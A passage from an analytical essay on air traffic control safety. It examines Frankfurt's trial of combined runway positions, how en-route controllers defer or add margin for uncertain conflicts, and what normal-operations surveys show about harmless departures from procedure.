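Eighty-five seconds is still useful on a crowded frequency. It is enough for 14 six-second exchanges, in which a controller could correct readbacks or answer unsure pilots. But if the airport uses the saved time for more arrivals, controllers will need the short call just to keep up, and will have less time to use the full wording with a crew that needs it. Hollnagel (2023), in *Human factors in control*, repeats the Frankfurt calculation and cites a "law of stretched systems", under which people use every improvement to work at a higher intensity.

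### One controller, one runway

Frankfurt's tower controllers use runway 25L for landings and the neighbouring runway 25C for departures. An aircraft that has landed on 25L has to cross 25C to reach its stand. In *Improving Runway Operations from a Car Park*, Daeunert (2017) describes how this worked when each runway had its own controller. The pilot stopped short of 25C, changed to the departure controller's frequency for permission to cross, and then went on to the apron, the area around the stands. Many controllers considered the extra frequency change a nuisance, but it was needed because two controllers may not operate one runway on different frequencies.

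Missed approaches caused more trouble. One departure route, designed for environmental reasons, crosses in front of the end of runway 25L, so an aircraft that abandoned its landing could conflict with one taking off. The two controllers had to coordinate, and they had sometimes misunderstood each other. One controller, who wanted to work both runways when traffic was light or moderate, said, "It is easier to coordinate with myself in my own head." Opponents replied that each extra aircraft on the frequency adds to the workload of a controller whose job is already complex.

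Both sides had a point. Using one controller for both runways avoids misunderstandings between colleagues, but it also means no colleague is watching the other runway who could catch a mistake.

After heated arguments, the tower had settled on one controller for each runway and closed the discussion. Daeunert's slides, *Improving Runway Operations from the Car Park*, list the instruction "Do not adapt working positions to the traffic situation". More and more controllers ignored the rule and kept aircraft on their own frequency to cross the other controller's runway. Daeunert was worried that only some controllers did this, and that each of them had their own method.

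He had already started to review procedures that controllers found annoying. The tower deleted those for which the only reason anyone could give was "It has always been done this way". One of Hollnagel's rules of thumb uses almost the same words, but there they replace a check, while here they were the reason for keeping a procedure.

### The trial

Daeunert and his colleagues invited ten controllers, some in favour of combined positions and some against, to discuss the runways. The group first put hourly traffic graphs on the wall and tried to work out which runways one person could handle at which times. They gave this up because the rules would have been very complicated. After several more meetings, they chose a one-year trial with a recommended traffic load and left the decision to the controllers.

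A safety assessment came first. The tower also checked the regulations and found that a controller can't delegate a runway but can delegate the traffic on it. Daeunert reports in *One Step at a Time* that the tower then held workshops because some controllers feared a congested frequency, a heavier workload and colleagues who would overdo it. In the workshops, both sides looked for an arrangement they could accept.

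The most important result was the "enough" rule. If anyone in the operations room said "enough", the controllers would split the positions again without discussion. They also agreed on a guidance value for the number of departures with permission to start their engines, which they could read on a screen. Above that value, they were to split the positions. Daeunert disliked the number because he thought controllers should decide for themselves what was enough. Questionnaires asked the controllers whether anyone had pressured them to split the positions, whether anything relevant to safety had happened and how comfortable they had felt.

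The controllers never really followed the guidance value. Daeunert saw this as a further adaptation and planned to abolish it. He also wanted the controller who had handed over their traffic to act as coordinator instead of sitting idle.

The controllers may have set the number too low, in which case ignoring it did little harm. But it was the only limit that somebody outside the room could have checked. Daeunert doesn't report how often or by how much traffic exceeded it, so it's hard to know whether the limit was too low or the controllers were ignoring a sensible one. For months, everyone had said the new method was fine, but a few months without trouble are weak evidence about the risk of a rare kind of accident.

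### The aircraft that approached a taxiway

Just as the tower was about to make these changes, an aircraft approached a taxiway instead of the runway while the positions were combined. Some controllers immediately blamed the trial. They called colleagues who liked combined positions "hot rods" and said they had told the controller concerned several times to split the positions, without success. They also argued that abolishing the guidance value would be dangerous.

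Daeunert investigated and found that only three aircraft had been on the frequency, well below the guidance value. He concluded that the incident had nothing to do with the trial. The tower then reintroduced the combined position.

There were only three aircraft, which is good evidence against overload but weaker evidence that the arrangement made no difference. A controller with one runway to watch might have noticed the aircraft earlier, and Hollnagel expects people to trade thoroughness for efficiency even in light traffic. Daeunert doesn't explain how the mistake was discovered, and he was investigating a trial he had promoted. An investigator with no stake in the trial might have reached the same conclusion, but the doubters would have had more reason to accept it.

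The complaint about earlier warnings also matters, whatever caused the incident. The "enough" rule was meant to make a colleague's request to split the positions final, so if the controller had refused such a request, the rule had already failed.

### Who says "enough", and when

An earlier incident at Frankfurt shows how little time there may be to speak. In *If What You Write Is Correct, We Must Shut Down Our Tower*, Daeunert describes a near-collision in 2011, when the airport had a different runway layout. One controller worked the parallel runways 25L and 25R, and a senior controller worked runway 18. On a fine day with little traffic, the supervisor went downstairs to a meeting, and the senior controller took on the supervisor's tasks.

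An hour later, storm gusts hit the airport. Heavy aircraft bound for runway 18 asked to use runway 25 instead. The senior controller released three departures from runway 25, which meant holding his own traffic until they had passed. Meanwhile, he telephoned for a replacement so that he could reduce the inbound flow. A colleague ran up to the tower and took over runway 18. He told her about two more released aircraft, but she had just seen the first of the three go by and counted it as one of the two. After the second passed, she cleared her own departure for take-off as the third began to roll. The two aircraft came within half a nautical mile of each other at the same altitude.

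Doing both jobs had been reasonable while traffic was light. When it no longer was, the senior controller was too busy to separate them quickly. Separating two jobs also requires a briefing, and this one went wrong. Afterwards, the tower required either the supervisor or a senior controller to do nothing but supervise. It also required a controller handing over a position to stay until the replacement had dealt with all significant aircraft.

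This makes Daeunert's later plan for a coordinator more important, because a second controller who has followed the traffic can take back a runway after a short briefing, while one coming up from the break room needs a full one.

Controllers may also be reluctant to ask for help. For *Making the choice to split sectors or not*, Bie (2021) interviewed controllers, supervisors and managers at Copenhagen's en-route centre. Most controllers enjoyed busy traffic and were proud to provide extra capacity. Supervisors and managers appreciated this because the work got done. Trainees had to show that they could call for a sector split at the right time before their colleagues accepted them, although experienced controllers also struggled with that decision.

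The Frankfurt rule allows for some of this, since anyone can say "enough" without having to justify it. The questionnaire seems less well designed, because the question Daeunert quotes is about pressure to separate the positions, while Bie's interviews suggest that pressure to keep them combined may be just as important.

### Making a shortcut official

While the tower prohibited combined positions, it couldn't assess them openly or teach a common method. Each controller improvised, and colleagues had to guess what the person at the next desk was doing. Once the tower allowed the practice, controllers could agree on how to do it and when to stop, and they could report problems without admitting that they had broken a rule.

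Daeunert compares this to a shortcut from the staff car park. He and his colleagues saved ten minutes by walking along a narrow ledge beside the entry road, with buses passing inches away. Instead of locking the door, the airport operator built a lit and fenced pavement along the same route. The comparison is a little generous to the trial, because the pavement separated people from the buses, while permission to work two runways leaves the workload unchanged and depends on somebody stopping in time.

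Allowing the practice may also make controllers less careful. When it was against the rules, they had a reason to choose quiet moments, because they knew they would have to answer for it if something went wrong. That reason is weaker once the practice is official, and any further departures start from a more permissive rule. Managers might also treat the second controller as spare and schedule fewer people. Nothing in Daeunert's account suggests that Frankfurt did this, but staffing matters wherever controllers combine positions, as they did at Washington before the 2025 collision.

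Official procedures don't remove the need for judgement either. *Reconfiguration of ATC Tower working positions as an adaptive strategy* (Zabratanska, 2026), a master's thesis at Lund University, used documents and interviews about particular decisions to examine how controllers at Gdańsk Tower in Poland merge and split the jobs of aerodrome controller, ground controller and tower assistant. It found that controllers relied on experience and anticipation, and that trust and team habits strongly influenced when they changed the arrangement. They often improvised where the written procedures fell short, much as Frankfurt's controllers departed from the guidance value.

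Zabratanska recommends training controllers in these changes of position, which is easier when the practice is legal. Interviews can show how controllers make the decision but not how much risk it adds, and Daeunert's account of the trial doesn't measure that risk either. A tower could start by recording how long its positions stay combined, how much traffic they handle and how often somebody says "enough".

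## En-route controllers: when to check, when to wait, when to add room

En-route controllers usually see a possible conflict several minutes before it could happen. They can gather more information immediately, leave the two aircraft alone and look again later, or move one of them far enough away that they no longer need to know whether the two would have conflicted. They make this choice afresh for each pair of aircraft, whereas Frankfurt's approach controllers use the same short reply for one arrival after another.

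In *Uncertainty management in enroute air traffic control*, Corver and Grote (2016) examined how controllers at the Swiss centres in Zurich and Geneva choose what to do when they are unsure. Corver stood behind controllers for 80 hours at Zurich and 50 at Geneva, watching more than 86 of them. She took notes, sketched traffic situations, and talked to controllers during breaks and after shifts. She also read the procedures and spoke to the engineers who maintained the computer systems. Afterwards she went through her notes, first for what had made controllers unsure and then for what they had done about it.

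In the Swiss teams, the radar executive did much the same job as the American radar controller. The second person, the radar planner, agreed changes with neighbouring sectors to try to solve conflicts before the aircraft arrived.

### Three ways to handle doubt

Controllers sometimes reduced uncertainty by finding out more. In one example, their systems gave conflicting information about whether they could use a block of military airspace. They telephoned to ask, and held back any plan that needed the airspace until they had an answer. Meanwhile, they worked out routes that avoided it.

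When finding out more would take too long, controllers planned around the uncertainty. If an airliner was going to cross the path of a light aircraft they were not in contact with, they might leave more than the minimum separation instead of trying to reach the light aircraft's pilot. In another case, a neighbouring centre had agreed to a solution but had not carried it out, and the Swiss controllers didn't know why. They kept their own aircraft on their frequency past the normal handoff point until they were sure of separation. Controllers also made backup plans. One accepted a level for a flight and told the next sector, "if he doesn't make it send it on a heading".

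Controllers also deliberately increased their uncertainty about where an aircraft would go, to give the next controller or the pilot more freedom. They could release an aircraft to the next sector before it reached the boundary, so that the next controller could start its descent or turn early. They let pilots choose when to descend, or fly a heading around a thunderstorm without a fixed point for rejoining the route.

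A release resembles one of Hollnagel's rules of thumb, "It will be checked later by someone else". But the Swiss controllers usually set limits on a release, remained responsible for the aircraft and could take it back at any time.

### What the choice depended on

Under time pressure, controllers tended to choose quick solutions. When the military occupied more airspace than usual during one session, the radar executive did "what is safe" and rearranged the traffic instead of looking up the procedure. Controllers' choices also depended on how well they could predict a problem. They could see where a thunderstorm was heading and move the holding patterns in advance, but for turbulence they had to collect reports before they could plan anything. They released an aircraft early only if there was enough free airspace and enough time to intervene.

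Planners left a conflict for the executive to solve later if several simple solutions would still be available, if the conflict might resolve itself, or if they didn't know what the executive or pilot would prefer. They did this only if the executive had time. Solving a conflict early makes traffic more predictable but may disrupt the arrival sequence or send an aircraft on an unnecessary detour. Waiting avoids these problems but gives the executive more work.

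### One possible conflict, three plans

In an invented example, two airliners cruise at 36,000 feet and 480 knots on tracks that cross at right angles. The first will reach the crossing point in 12 minutes and the second a minute later. At equal speeds, the closest they will come is

8 miles a minute × 1 minute ÷ √2 ≈ 5.7 miles.

The minimum is 5 miles, so this is not quite a conflict. But the distance falls to 4.9 miles if the wind makes the second aircraft 5 knots faster, and rises to 6.4 miles if the wind makes it 5 knots slower. When the first aircraft is four minutes from the crossing, a further 5-knot change in speed would alter the distance by just 0.3 miles. Waiting therefore gives the controller a better prediction but less time to act on it.

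A controller who wants to reduce the uncertainty can remeasure the gap with eight minutes to go and again with four. If the gap is too small, the fallback is a level change, which SKYbrary's *Conflict Solving* describes as the typical solution for two aircraft in level flight.

To allow for the uncertainty, the controller can ask the second aircraft to slow down by 15 knots. The aircraft will then pass 7.9 miles apart, or 7.1 if a 5-knot speed error also brings them closer together. The second aircraft will reach the crossing 25 seconds later than planned.

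If the second aircraft is due to descend soon anyway, the controller can let its pilot start down to 34,000 feet at any time, as long as the aircraft is level 40 miles before the crossing. This increases the uncertainty, because the pilot has up to eight minutes in which to begin the descent. The controller first has to make sure that no other aircraft will be in the way, whenever the descent begins.

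The table assumes five seconds for a look at the radar and ten for an instruction and its readback.

| Plan | Controller's time | Margin | Risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure again twice | 10 seconds, or more if the aircraft must change level | 0.7 miles above the minimum, if the wind holds | The controller forgets to look, or looks too late |
| Slow the second aircraft | 15 seconds, including one later look | 2.9 miles above the minimum | A short delay, perhaps for nothing; the pilot may not slow down enough |
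| Let the pilot choose when to descend | 15 seconds, plus a search for traffic below | 2,000 feet, once the aircraft is level | The pilot descends late, which leaves about four minutes to fix it |

Waiting takes the least time if all goes well. It makes sense in a quiet sector but is a poor choice if the controller may be talking to someone else eight minutes later.

Geneva's controllers had software that listed pairs of aircraft predicted to pass within 10 or 15 miles of each other, so it would probably have listed this pair. Zurich's controllers had to find such pairs themselves. Even at Geneva, the predictions did not allow for uncertainty about the wind, the deciding factor here, so controllers had to judge it from experience.

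### The closing window

A second look is useful only while the controller still has time to act on the result. At 1,000 feet a minute, a 1,000-foot level change takes a minute, plus the time for the call and the pilot's reaction. Four minutes is enough for that, but one minute may not be. SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* lists late and more abrupt manoeuvres, conflict alerts and loss of separation among the results of finding a conflict too late.

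Stathis Malakis is a Greek tower and approach controller with a doctorate in cognitive systems engineering. In *Making Sense of Goal Conflicts and Tradeoffs in Air Traffic Management* (2019), he writes that controllers who aren't sure how to solve a problem may prepare for several outcomes, with a preferred plan and some backups. As time runs out, they have to commit to one. Approach controllers with a complicated stream of arrivals may put off arranging the sequence until a new plan would be impractical or even unsafe. Pilots face the same problem when they continue towards an airport in bad weather, because after a certain distance they may no longer have the fuel to divert safely.

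A backup plan can thus stop being possible without anyone deciding to give it up, and the controller may still believe it is available.

Waiting can also be the cautious option. Malakis gives the example of a supervisor whose surveillance system has failed and come back. The supervisor may keep traffic below normal to see if the system is stable. This delays flights and gives neighbouring units more work, but the situation is safe while the supervisor waits. In the invented conflict, by contrast, the aircraft keep moving towards each other while the controller waits.

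### Pressures that conflict in combination

Malakis also argues that controllers can deal with most demands one at a time but not always together. In his example, a security problem in the terminal makes a flight miss its departure slot, and the flow-management system gives it a new slot an hour later. The flight needs to leave soon because its destination airport closes at night. Another flight has landed and is waiting on the taxiway for the same parking stand. The tower controllers are already working above their capacity because of a wave of departures. They may end up cancelling the slot restriction so that the delayed flight can leave.

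The same thing can happen to checks a controller has put off. Suppose three pairs of aircraft like the invented one all need a second look in the same minute, and all turn out to be too close. If each level change takes 30 seconds of attention, the controller needs 90 seconds and has only 60. Each backup plan would have worked on its own, and a researcher who asked about them one by one would have found nothing wrong. Frankfurt's senior controller was in a similar position during the 2011 storm.

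Malakis puts much of the responsibility on organisations, which create the conflicting goals and leave controllers to reconcile them. Managers can also add room. In the same issue of HindSight magazine as Malakis's article (*Goal Conflicts and Trade-Offs*, 2019), Alex Bristol, chief executive of the Swiss provider skyguide, recalls deciding that safety margins at Zurich Airport had become too small over the years, partly because of political pressure over noise. With the agreement of its partners at the airport, skyguide gave up some capacity to restore the margins.

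### Deferred checks and dropped checks

Under Hollnagel's principle, a controller who leaves the pair of aircraft alone is choosing efficiency, but they may be either deferring a check or dropping it. A controller defers a check if they know when they will look again and what they will do if the separation looks too small, and will still have time to do it. A controller who assumes 5.7 miles will be enough and doesn't plan to look again has dropped the check. The aircraft usually pass safely either way.

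Deferring a check can be more thorough than making it immediately, because the prediction is better later. But a deferred check can become a missed one if the controller forgets it or if the fallback is no longer available by then.

The best figures on how common each response is come from *Air Traffic Control Specialist Decision Making and Strategic Planning* (D'Arcy and Della Rocco, 2001), a report for the FAA based on interviews with 100 American controllers. Of the en-route controllers, 54 of 66 said it was sometimes better to wait and see when they were unsure whether there was a conflict, compared with 8 of 30 in towers and approach facilities, where there is less time.

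Of all 100 controllers, 65 said they always tried to form a backup plan, five sometimes did and 16 did not. The interviewers counted a plan only if the controller had thought it out before giving the first instruction; knowing that something else could be done wasn't enough. D'Arcy and Della Rocco report the answers on waiting and backup plans separately, so it isn't clear how many controllers waited without a plan. But even if all 16 controllers without backup plans were among the 62 who sometimes waited, they would make up only about a quarter of that group, so most waiting, as controllers describe it, is deferral.

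American controllers use the gambling phrase "bet on the come" to mean roughly not ensuring separation and trusting that it will work out. Some controllers said this was one of the situations in which they made a backup plan, because they would "need a way out", but others evidently bet without one.

Hollnagel's principle suggests that controllers check less as traffic rises. In the interviews, 32 controllers said they became more conservative under very high workload, 19 said they acted early instead of waiting, and nine said they avoided solutions that they would have to monitor. A controller who separates two aircraft early has fewer checks to make later, so fewer checks would not show that the controller was being less careful. However, 43 of the 79 who gave a clear answer said that under high workload they took the first satisfactory solution they thought of, which gives Hollnagel's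 principle some support. All these answers describe what controllers believe they do, and few people would tell an interviewer that they become careless when busy.

### Reminders and recent fieldwork

When a controller decides to wait, much depends on remembering to look again. For *Cognitive Task Analyses of Air Traffic Management (ATM) Workforce*, Hall, Grigg and colleagues (2025) watched about 60 hours of work at the Seattle, Oakland and Miami en-route centres in April and May 2025. Some controllers put a ring around an aircraft on the display as a reminder that another might come too close. With the ring there, the controller no longer has to hold the whole plan in memory, though it doesn't ensure a second look.

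They also watched a supervisor defer a decision well. The supervisor expected a sector to become busy enough to split and saw that a controller was due back from a break before the traffic arrived. The supervisor checked this fallback with a quick intercom call, making sure the controller would be back on time rather than relying on the schedule.

Automation may be changing how far ahead controllers plan. Lamoureux, Kramer and Dulude (2024), of the Canadian provider NAV CANADA, observed and interviewed eight controllers in four units. Controllers there now spend less time planning ahead of the traffic and more time validating information over a shorter period, and automatic alerts warn them of events they need to know about. An alert is a better reminder than memory if it comes while there is still time to act, but a study of eight controllers is too small to show how often that happens.

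Research on automation raises the same issue of timing. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) asked expert controllers in workshops what they would let automation do, when control should pass between controller and software, and how far ahead they would need to see. Workshops can establish what controllers would accept, but not how they would act on a busy shift.

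### What an observer can't see

An observer standing behind a controller can record a call to a pilot, a ring on the display or an aircraft kept on the frequency. If the observer sees no check, the controller may have glanced at the label without touching anything, decided that the check could wait, or forgotten it.

Backup plans are equally hard to observe. Corver and Grote heard some of them because controllers shared them with colleagues, especially plans they were likely to need. More than one controller said, "There is always a backup plan". That may be true, but an observer can't tell an unspoken plan from one the controller thought of only when asked. In the American interviews, 16 controllers said they made no backup plans.

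Researchers have tried several ways to study how controllers make decisions. *Integrated Task and Job Analysis of Air Traffic Controllers* (1999), a EUROCONTROL study of five European centres, combined observation with interviews afterwards and had controllers reconstruct the progress of flights. Meyer, Boonsong and colleagues tracked controllers' eye movements to identify the cues behind their decisions. Eye-tracking can show that a controller looked at a label, but not that they compared it with anything. A more direct test would be to pause a simulation and ask the controller when they next intend to look at a pair of aircraft and what they will do if the gap has shrunk.

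The timing of the observation also matters, because Hall and colleagues began recording when a controller received the briefing from the person they were relieving. Some of the American interviewees said they started building their picture of the traffic before that, and those who gave a number had already planned an average of 3.5 actions by the time they took over.

Another weakness of interviews is that controllers seem to notice betting more readily in people unlike themselves. When asked whether novices or experienced controllers bet more often, 31 controllers said there was no difference, 20 said novices and 15 said experienced controllers. Those who named novices averaged 20.1 years' experience, and those who named experienced controllers averaged 14.4.

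The Swiss study has its own limits. Corver did all the observing and sorting herself and worked for skyguide, which ran both centres. The controllers were volunteers, and she saw no emergencies. Following earlier researchers, she and Grote defined uncertainty as a "sense of doubt that blocks or delays action". This definition suits a study of how controllers handle doubt, but it leaves out controllers who are confident but wrong, as they were in many of the incidents caused by unchecked beliefs. A controller who is sure that an aircraft is at the right level has no reason to look again, add room or prepare a fallback.

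## Surveys of normal shifts: how often departures from procedure do no harm

Since the mid-2000s, air traffic services in about ten countries have had trained controllers watch others on ordinary shifts and record departures from procedure, whether or not they had consequences. An observer may notice a missing check that the controller couldn't mention in an interview. These surveys are the most direct evidence for Hollnagel's claim that shortcuts usually succeed.

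### What the observers record

The best-known method is the Normal Operations Safety Survey (NOSS), which ICAO, the University of Texas and several air traffic services adapted from a survey of airline cockpits. An observer sits behind a controller for about an hour and takes notes, then writes an account of the session and gives each event a code from a list. Reviewers compare the coded events with the written procedures before anyone counts them. Controllers can refuse to take part, and managers may not use the records to discipline anyone.

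The codes follow a framework called threat and error management. A threat is something outside the controller's influence that makes the work harder, such as a thunderstorm, a blocked radio call or a colleague's mistake. An error is an action or omission by the observed controller that departs from what the organisation or the controller intended. An undesired state is a traffic situation with a reduced safety margin, such as an aircraft in the wrong place on a runway. Controllers at Washington had no training in this framework before the 2025 collision.

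In these surveys, "error" covers slips, lapses, violations, shortcuts, workarounds and mistakes, according to Henry's *Normal Operations Safety Survey (NOSS) and Threat and Error Management (TEM)*. A controller who forgets a checklist once therefore gets the same code as one who stopped using it years ago.

SKYbrary's *Normal Operations Safety Survey (NOSS) in ATM* (2022) defines a normal operation as one without any accident, incident or other event that requires a report or an investigation. If such an event happens, the observer stops recording. The surveys therefore measure how often errors do no harm in a sample that leaves out the worst outcomes.

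### Three observations from Finland

The first European trial took place in August 2006 at Finavia, which then ran Finland's air traffic control. Patterson's *Finavia NOSS Trial Report* (2007) describes 63 observations by six observers: 41 at the Tampere en-route centre, 13 in Helsinki's tower and nine in its approach unit.

In one of them, the threat was a radio transmission blocked at a critical moment. The controller was busy with other tasks and couldn't respond. The controller then made an error, failing to note which runway a departing flight was going to use and telling its pilot to line up on a runway the aircraft was only supposed to cross. This led to an undesired state, with the aircraft about to line up on the wrong runway. The controller cleared the pilot to cross instead just before the aircraft turned, and the observer recorded no incident. Patterson doesn't say whether any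 other aircraft was about to use that runway.

In another observation, a controller had not slowed an arriving flight enough. It was 4 miles behind the aircraft ahead and 100 knots faster, so the gap would have shrunk to the 3-mile minimum in 36 seconds. The controller recovered by telling the pilot to slow to final approach speed, and then asking the tower controller whether both aircraft were in sight. They were, so the controller switched to a rule that allowed a gap of less than 3 miles.

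An undesired state can also arise without any error. During one session at Helsinki, aircraft crossed a runway 25 times, and 13 of those crossings were in front of a landing aircraft less than a minute from the threshold. As a result, the controller gave several landing clearances late. The observer coded the layout of the runways and taxiways as the threat and recorded no error, because the controller was using the airport as designed.

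### How often an error led to something worse

Two other surveys give comparable figures. For *Management of Threats and Errors in Normal Operations of Assistant Controllers* (Yeung, 2007), an observer watched 24 assistant controllers in Hong Kong, each for a whole shift. Assistants agree transfers with neighbouring centres and pass flight details to the controllers, but don't direct aircraft. *Ensuring Safe Performance in ATC Operations* (EUROCONTROL/FAA, 2011) summarises American trials with ten controllers at each of two en-route centres, Minneapolis and Indianapolis.

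| Survey | Time observed | Errors per hour | Errors nobody appeared to notice | Errors that led to an undesired state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland (Patterson) | 54 hours | 3.2 | 109 of 174 (63%) | 4 of 176 (2%) |
| Hong Kong (Yeung) | 116 hours | 1.9 | 161 of 225 (72%) | At most 3 of 225 (1%) |
| United States (EUROCONTROL/FAA) | Over 230 hours | 2 | Not given | 13% |

In Finland, another five errors led to a further error but not to an undesired state, so 95% had no consequence that the observers could see. In Australia, too, very few controller errors led to another error or an undesired state during five rounds of NOSS between 2012 and 2017, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Communication threats and errors for air traffic control*, which gives no percentages.

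The American share is more than five times the Finnish one, but the gap probably reflects differences in coding as much as differences in safety. The Finnish observers recorded 26 undesired states, or about one every two hours, compared with one every four hours in the American trials. They linked only four of the 26 to a controller's error, and for most of the others they coded either a threat as the cause or no cause at all. An analyst who looked harder for an error behind each undesired state would have reported a higher share.

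The categories were also loosely defined. One of the most common undesired states in Finland was "lack of separation assurance", which somebody had marked "This is vague!!!" in the codebook. The observers complained that some undesired states were so close to reportable events that recording one would technically have ended the session.

Even so, all three surveys support the first half of Hollnagel's claim. Controllers made two or three errors an hour, and at least 87% of those errors didn't lead to an undesired state.

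### Why most errors did no harm

In these surveys, most errors did no harm even though nobody appeared to notice them. Patterson warns that some controllers may have noticed an error and decided it didn't matter, which an observer can't distinguish from missing it.

In the Finnish figures, radar executives made 130 of the errors and noticed 29 of these themselves. The planners working with them noticed ten, and pilots and automatic systems noticed two each. Checks by planners, pilots and automatic systems therefore explain only a small part of the good record. Most of the errors were harmless because nothing depended on them at the time. Many, such as chatting about something other than work, needed no correction, so the counts don't measure how often planners failed.

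A planner who catches a wrong level will probably catch a similar one tomorrow. But if the wrong level was harmless only because the sky was empty, the same error may do harm on a busier day.

In a case from Hong Kong, a flight progress strip gave an implausible airspeed for an Airbus A319. The flight data operator, the assistant and the controller all handled the strip without noticing the error. Yeung thinks they relied too much on the computer that had printed it. In another case, an assistant passed strips from the operator to the controller without looking at them. Both cases resemble Hollnagel's "It has been checked earlier by someone else", although in the first the "someone else" was a computer.

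### The commonest departures

In Finland, the most frequent code was "correct procedure not used", with 27 cases. Distracting conversation followed with 25, incomplete briefings or coordination with 17, and missed calls with 13. In ten cases, controllers didn't use a checklist or reference document, or didn't check their equipment.

The most common error among Australian en-route and tower controllers was failing to use required checklists. Among controllers handling arrivals and departures near airports, it was non-standard phraseology, so Frankfurt's shortened calls are not unusual.

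Controllers did much better with readbacks than with checklists. The Finnish observers recorded 18 readback errors by pilots and only one case of a controller failing to notice a wrong readback. If that case was one of the 18, controllers caught 94% of the errors. The true figure may be lower, because an observer who expects to hear the right level can mishear the readback in the same way as the controller. Even so, controllers seem to be far more careful with a check that often finds something than with one that rarely does, as one would expect if they spend their limited time where it is most useful.

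Errors were concentrated at changes of shift, when one controller briefs another and leaves. In Finland, 29 of the 176 errors were connected with taking over, opening or closing a position, and 13 of those were incomplete briefings. In Hong Kong, the observer saw 162 such changes. Assistants gave nine incomplete or wrong briefings and received ten incomplete ones, together about 12% of the changes. One assistant hurried through the briefing and left immediately to avoid waiting half an hour for the next staff bus.

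An incomplete briefing may cause trouble only after the observer has gone. If an outgoing controller forgets to mention a closed taxiway and no pilot needs it for another two hours, the survey will count the omission as harmless. Such omissions aren't inevitable. The American trials found that the briefings and the use of a checklist for them were strengths of the two centres, and few undesired states there were related to a change of controller.

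### Deliberate departures and slips

Most of these figures mix shortcuts with honest mistakes, although Hollnagel's argument is mainly about shortcuts. Yeung separated the two and classed 60 of the 225 errors in Hong Kong as intentional.

| Type of error | Intentional | All | Share intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 24 | 60 | 40% |
| Procedure | 34 | 137 | 25% |
| Equipment | 2 | 28 | 7% |
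| Total | 60 | 225 | 27% |

Almost three-quarters of the errors were therefore not deliberate shortcuts. An assistant who types the wrong transponder code hasn't traded thoroughness for efficiency, except perhaps by not rechecking it.

In one of the deliberate cases, an assistant who needed the bathroom muted the intercom buzzer, presumably to spare colleagues the noise. The assistant told the controller that the position would be empty for a while but didn't mention the buzzer. If a neighbouring centre had called with an urgent message, nobody would have heard it, but no harm resulted.

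Yeung doesn't report the outcomes of deliberate departures separately, but the survey recorded only three undesired states, so even if deliberate departures caused all three, 57 of the 60 (95%) were harmless. Yeung attributes the three states to errors in one part of the thesis and to threats in another, so all 60 departures may have been harmless. Even that would not prove that such departures are safe, because 60 harmless departures are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%.

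The Finnish data weakly suggest the opposite. Of the 27 cases of "correct procedure not used", four (15%) led to another error or an undesired state, compared with five of the other 149 errors (3%). The 27 cases probably include many deliberate departures and some cases of forgetting. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they are a reason to doubt that skipping a procedure is as harmless as the average error.

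However, the observers at Tampere also recorded 24 occasions when another controller's departure from procedure created a threat for the controller they were watching, who dealt with it each time.

### Two common shortcuts and two opposite decisions

Managers who learn that a shortcut is common and usually harmless still must decide how to respond. Henry, who directs the organisation that runs many of these surveys, gives two examples from control towers.

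In about half the observations of one local controller's position, the controller violated procedure by giving departing aircraft a heading without first coordinating it with the departure controller. The managers judged the practice safe and efficient, and wrote an agreement between the two units that made it legal, much as Frankfurt's tower did with combined positions.

In the other example, controllers did not always scan the runway before clearing aircraft to take off or land. The managers kept the rule requiring the scan. The survey had found that unnecessary automatic messages and sorting flight strips kept controllers looking down, so the managers had the messages filtered and gave the sorting to an assistant. They also emphasized watching the runway more in training and proficiency checks. Leveson would probably approve, because they changed the conditions that led controllers to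 look away instead of relying only on telling them to try harder.

Both shortcuts were common, and if the shifts were normal by the survey's definition, neither caused an incident while the observers were there. Their harmless outcomes therefore can't explain why the managers treated them differently. The important difference is the worst that could follow. A departure controller can see an unexpected heading on the radar and may have time to correct it, but a controller who clears an aircraft to land on an unscanned runway may not discover a vehicle there in time.

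### Day 2 Day surveys

NATS, the main British air traffic service, developed a survey called Day 2 Day that records good practice instead of errors. This makes it closer to Safety-II, which focuses on how work goes right. The observer chooses one or two of five subjects: visual scanning, active listening, strip management, writing and reading strips in step with the radio calls, and "defensive controlling", which means leaving a safe way out in case a pilot or colleague doesn't do as expected. After the session, the observer records whether the controller used each technique always, sometimes or never.

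The observer then discusses the session with the controller, a step NOSS doesn't include. This helps with checks the controller makes mentally, since the observer can ask whether the controller had noticed a wrong level and decided to leave it. But as in other interviews, people may come up with a reason afterwards.

Observations at one NATS unit, and discussions with controllers from the sectors concerned, suggested that a pattern of errors in incidents came from the way controllers scanned the radar and the strips. Managers had thought the cause was poor strip management. The unit began to track eye movements to find out where controllers should be looking.

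EUROCONTROL/FAA also report that, over more than 1,000 sets of observations, a unit's survey results match its incident record "almost exactly". If true, this would be an important qualification to the idea that shortcuts are just normal variation, because units with weaker everyday habits would also have the corresponding incidents. But the white paper gives no figures for the match, and it's easy to see a resemblance between two lists of problems after the fact.

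A second survey a few years after the first could also detect drift, provided that the observers use the same definitions. In *The safety factor*, Williams-Skingley, Isaac and Deamer describe drift as a danger even in very safe industries. When British and Irish observers studied coordination between London and Shannon in 2009, they found small improvements in some practices since an earlier round.

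### Controllers who know that somebody is watching

EUROCONTROL/FAA are too confident in claiming that controllers behave naturally in these surveys because the observer isn't testing them. Henry's earlier presentation, *Normal Operations Safety Survey (NOSS)*, describes a scale from "angel performance" during a formal check to natural performance when nobody is there. Performance in front of a survey observer falls somewhere in between, and is closer to natural if the controllers trust the survey.

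Controllers do seem to relax under observation. The Finnish controllers chatted about other things in front of the observers so often that it became one of the most common errors. Henry reports that controllers recognised themselves in the results, with comments such as "That's how we move traffic", while the people who conduct formal checks were more surprised than other groups, because they had been seeing something closer to work-as-imagined. Even so, controllers are unlikely to show an observing colleague their most embarrassing shortcuts, so the surveys probably undercount deliberate departures.

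The effect of relying on volunteers varies between surveys. In Finland, nobody refused when an observer approached them, although one person had asked beforehand not to be observed. In Hong Kong, 24 of the 71 active assistants volunteered, and the others may have worked differently.

An observer can also prevent the harm the survey is trying to measure. The Hong Kong observer was supposed to stay in the background, but pointed out two errors that would otherwise have developed into undesired states. If we add those two to the three undesired states in the survey, the share of errors with consequences rises from at most 1.3% to at most 2.2%.

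### Failures too rare for a survey

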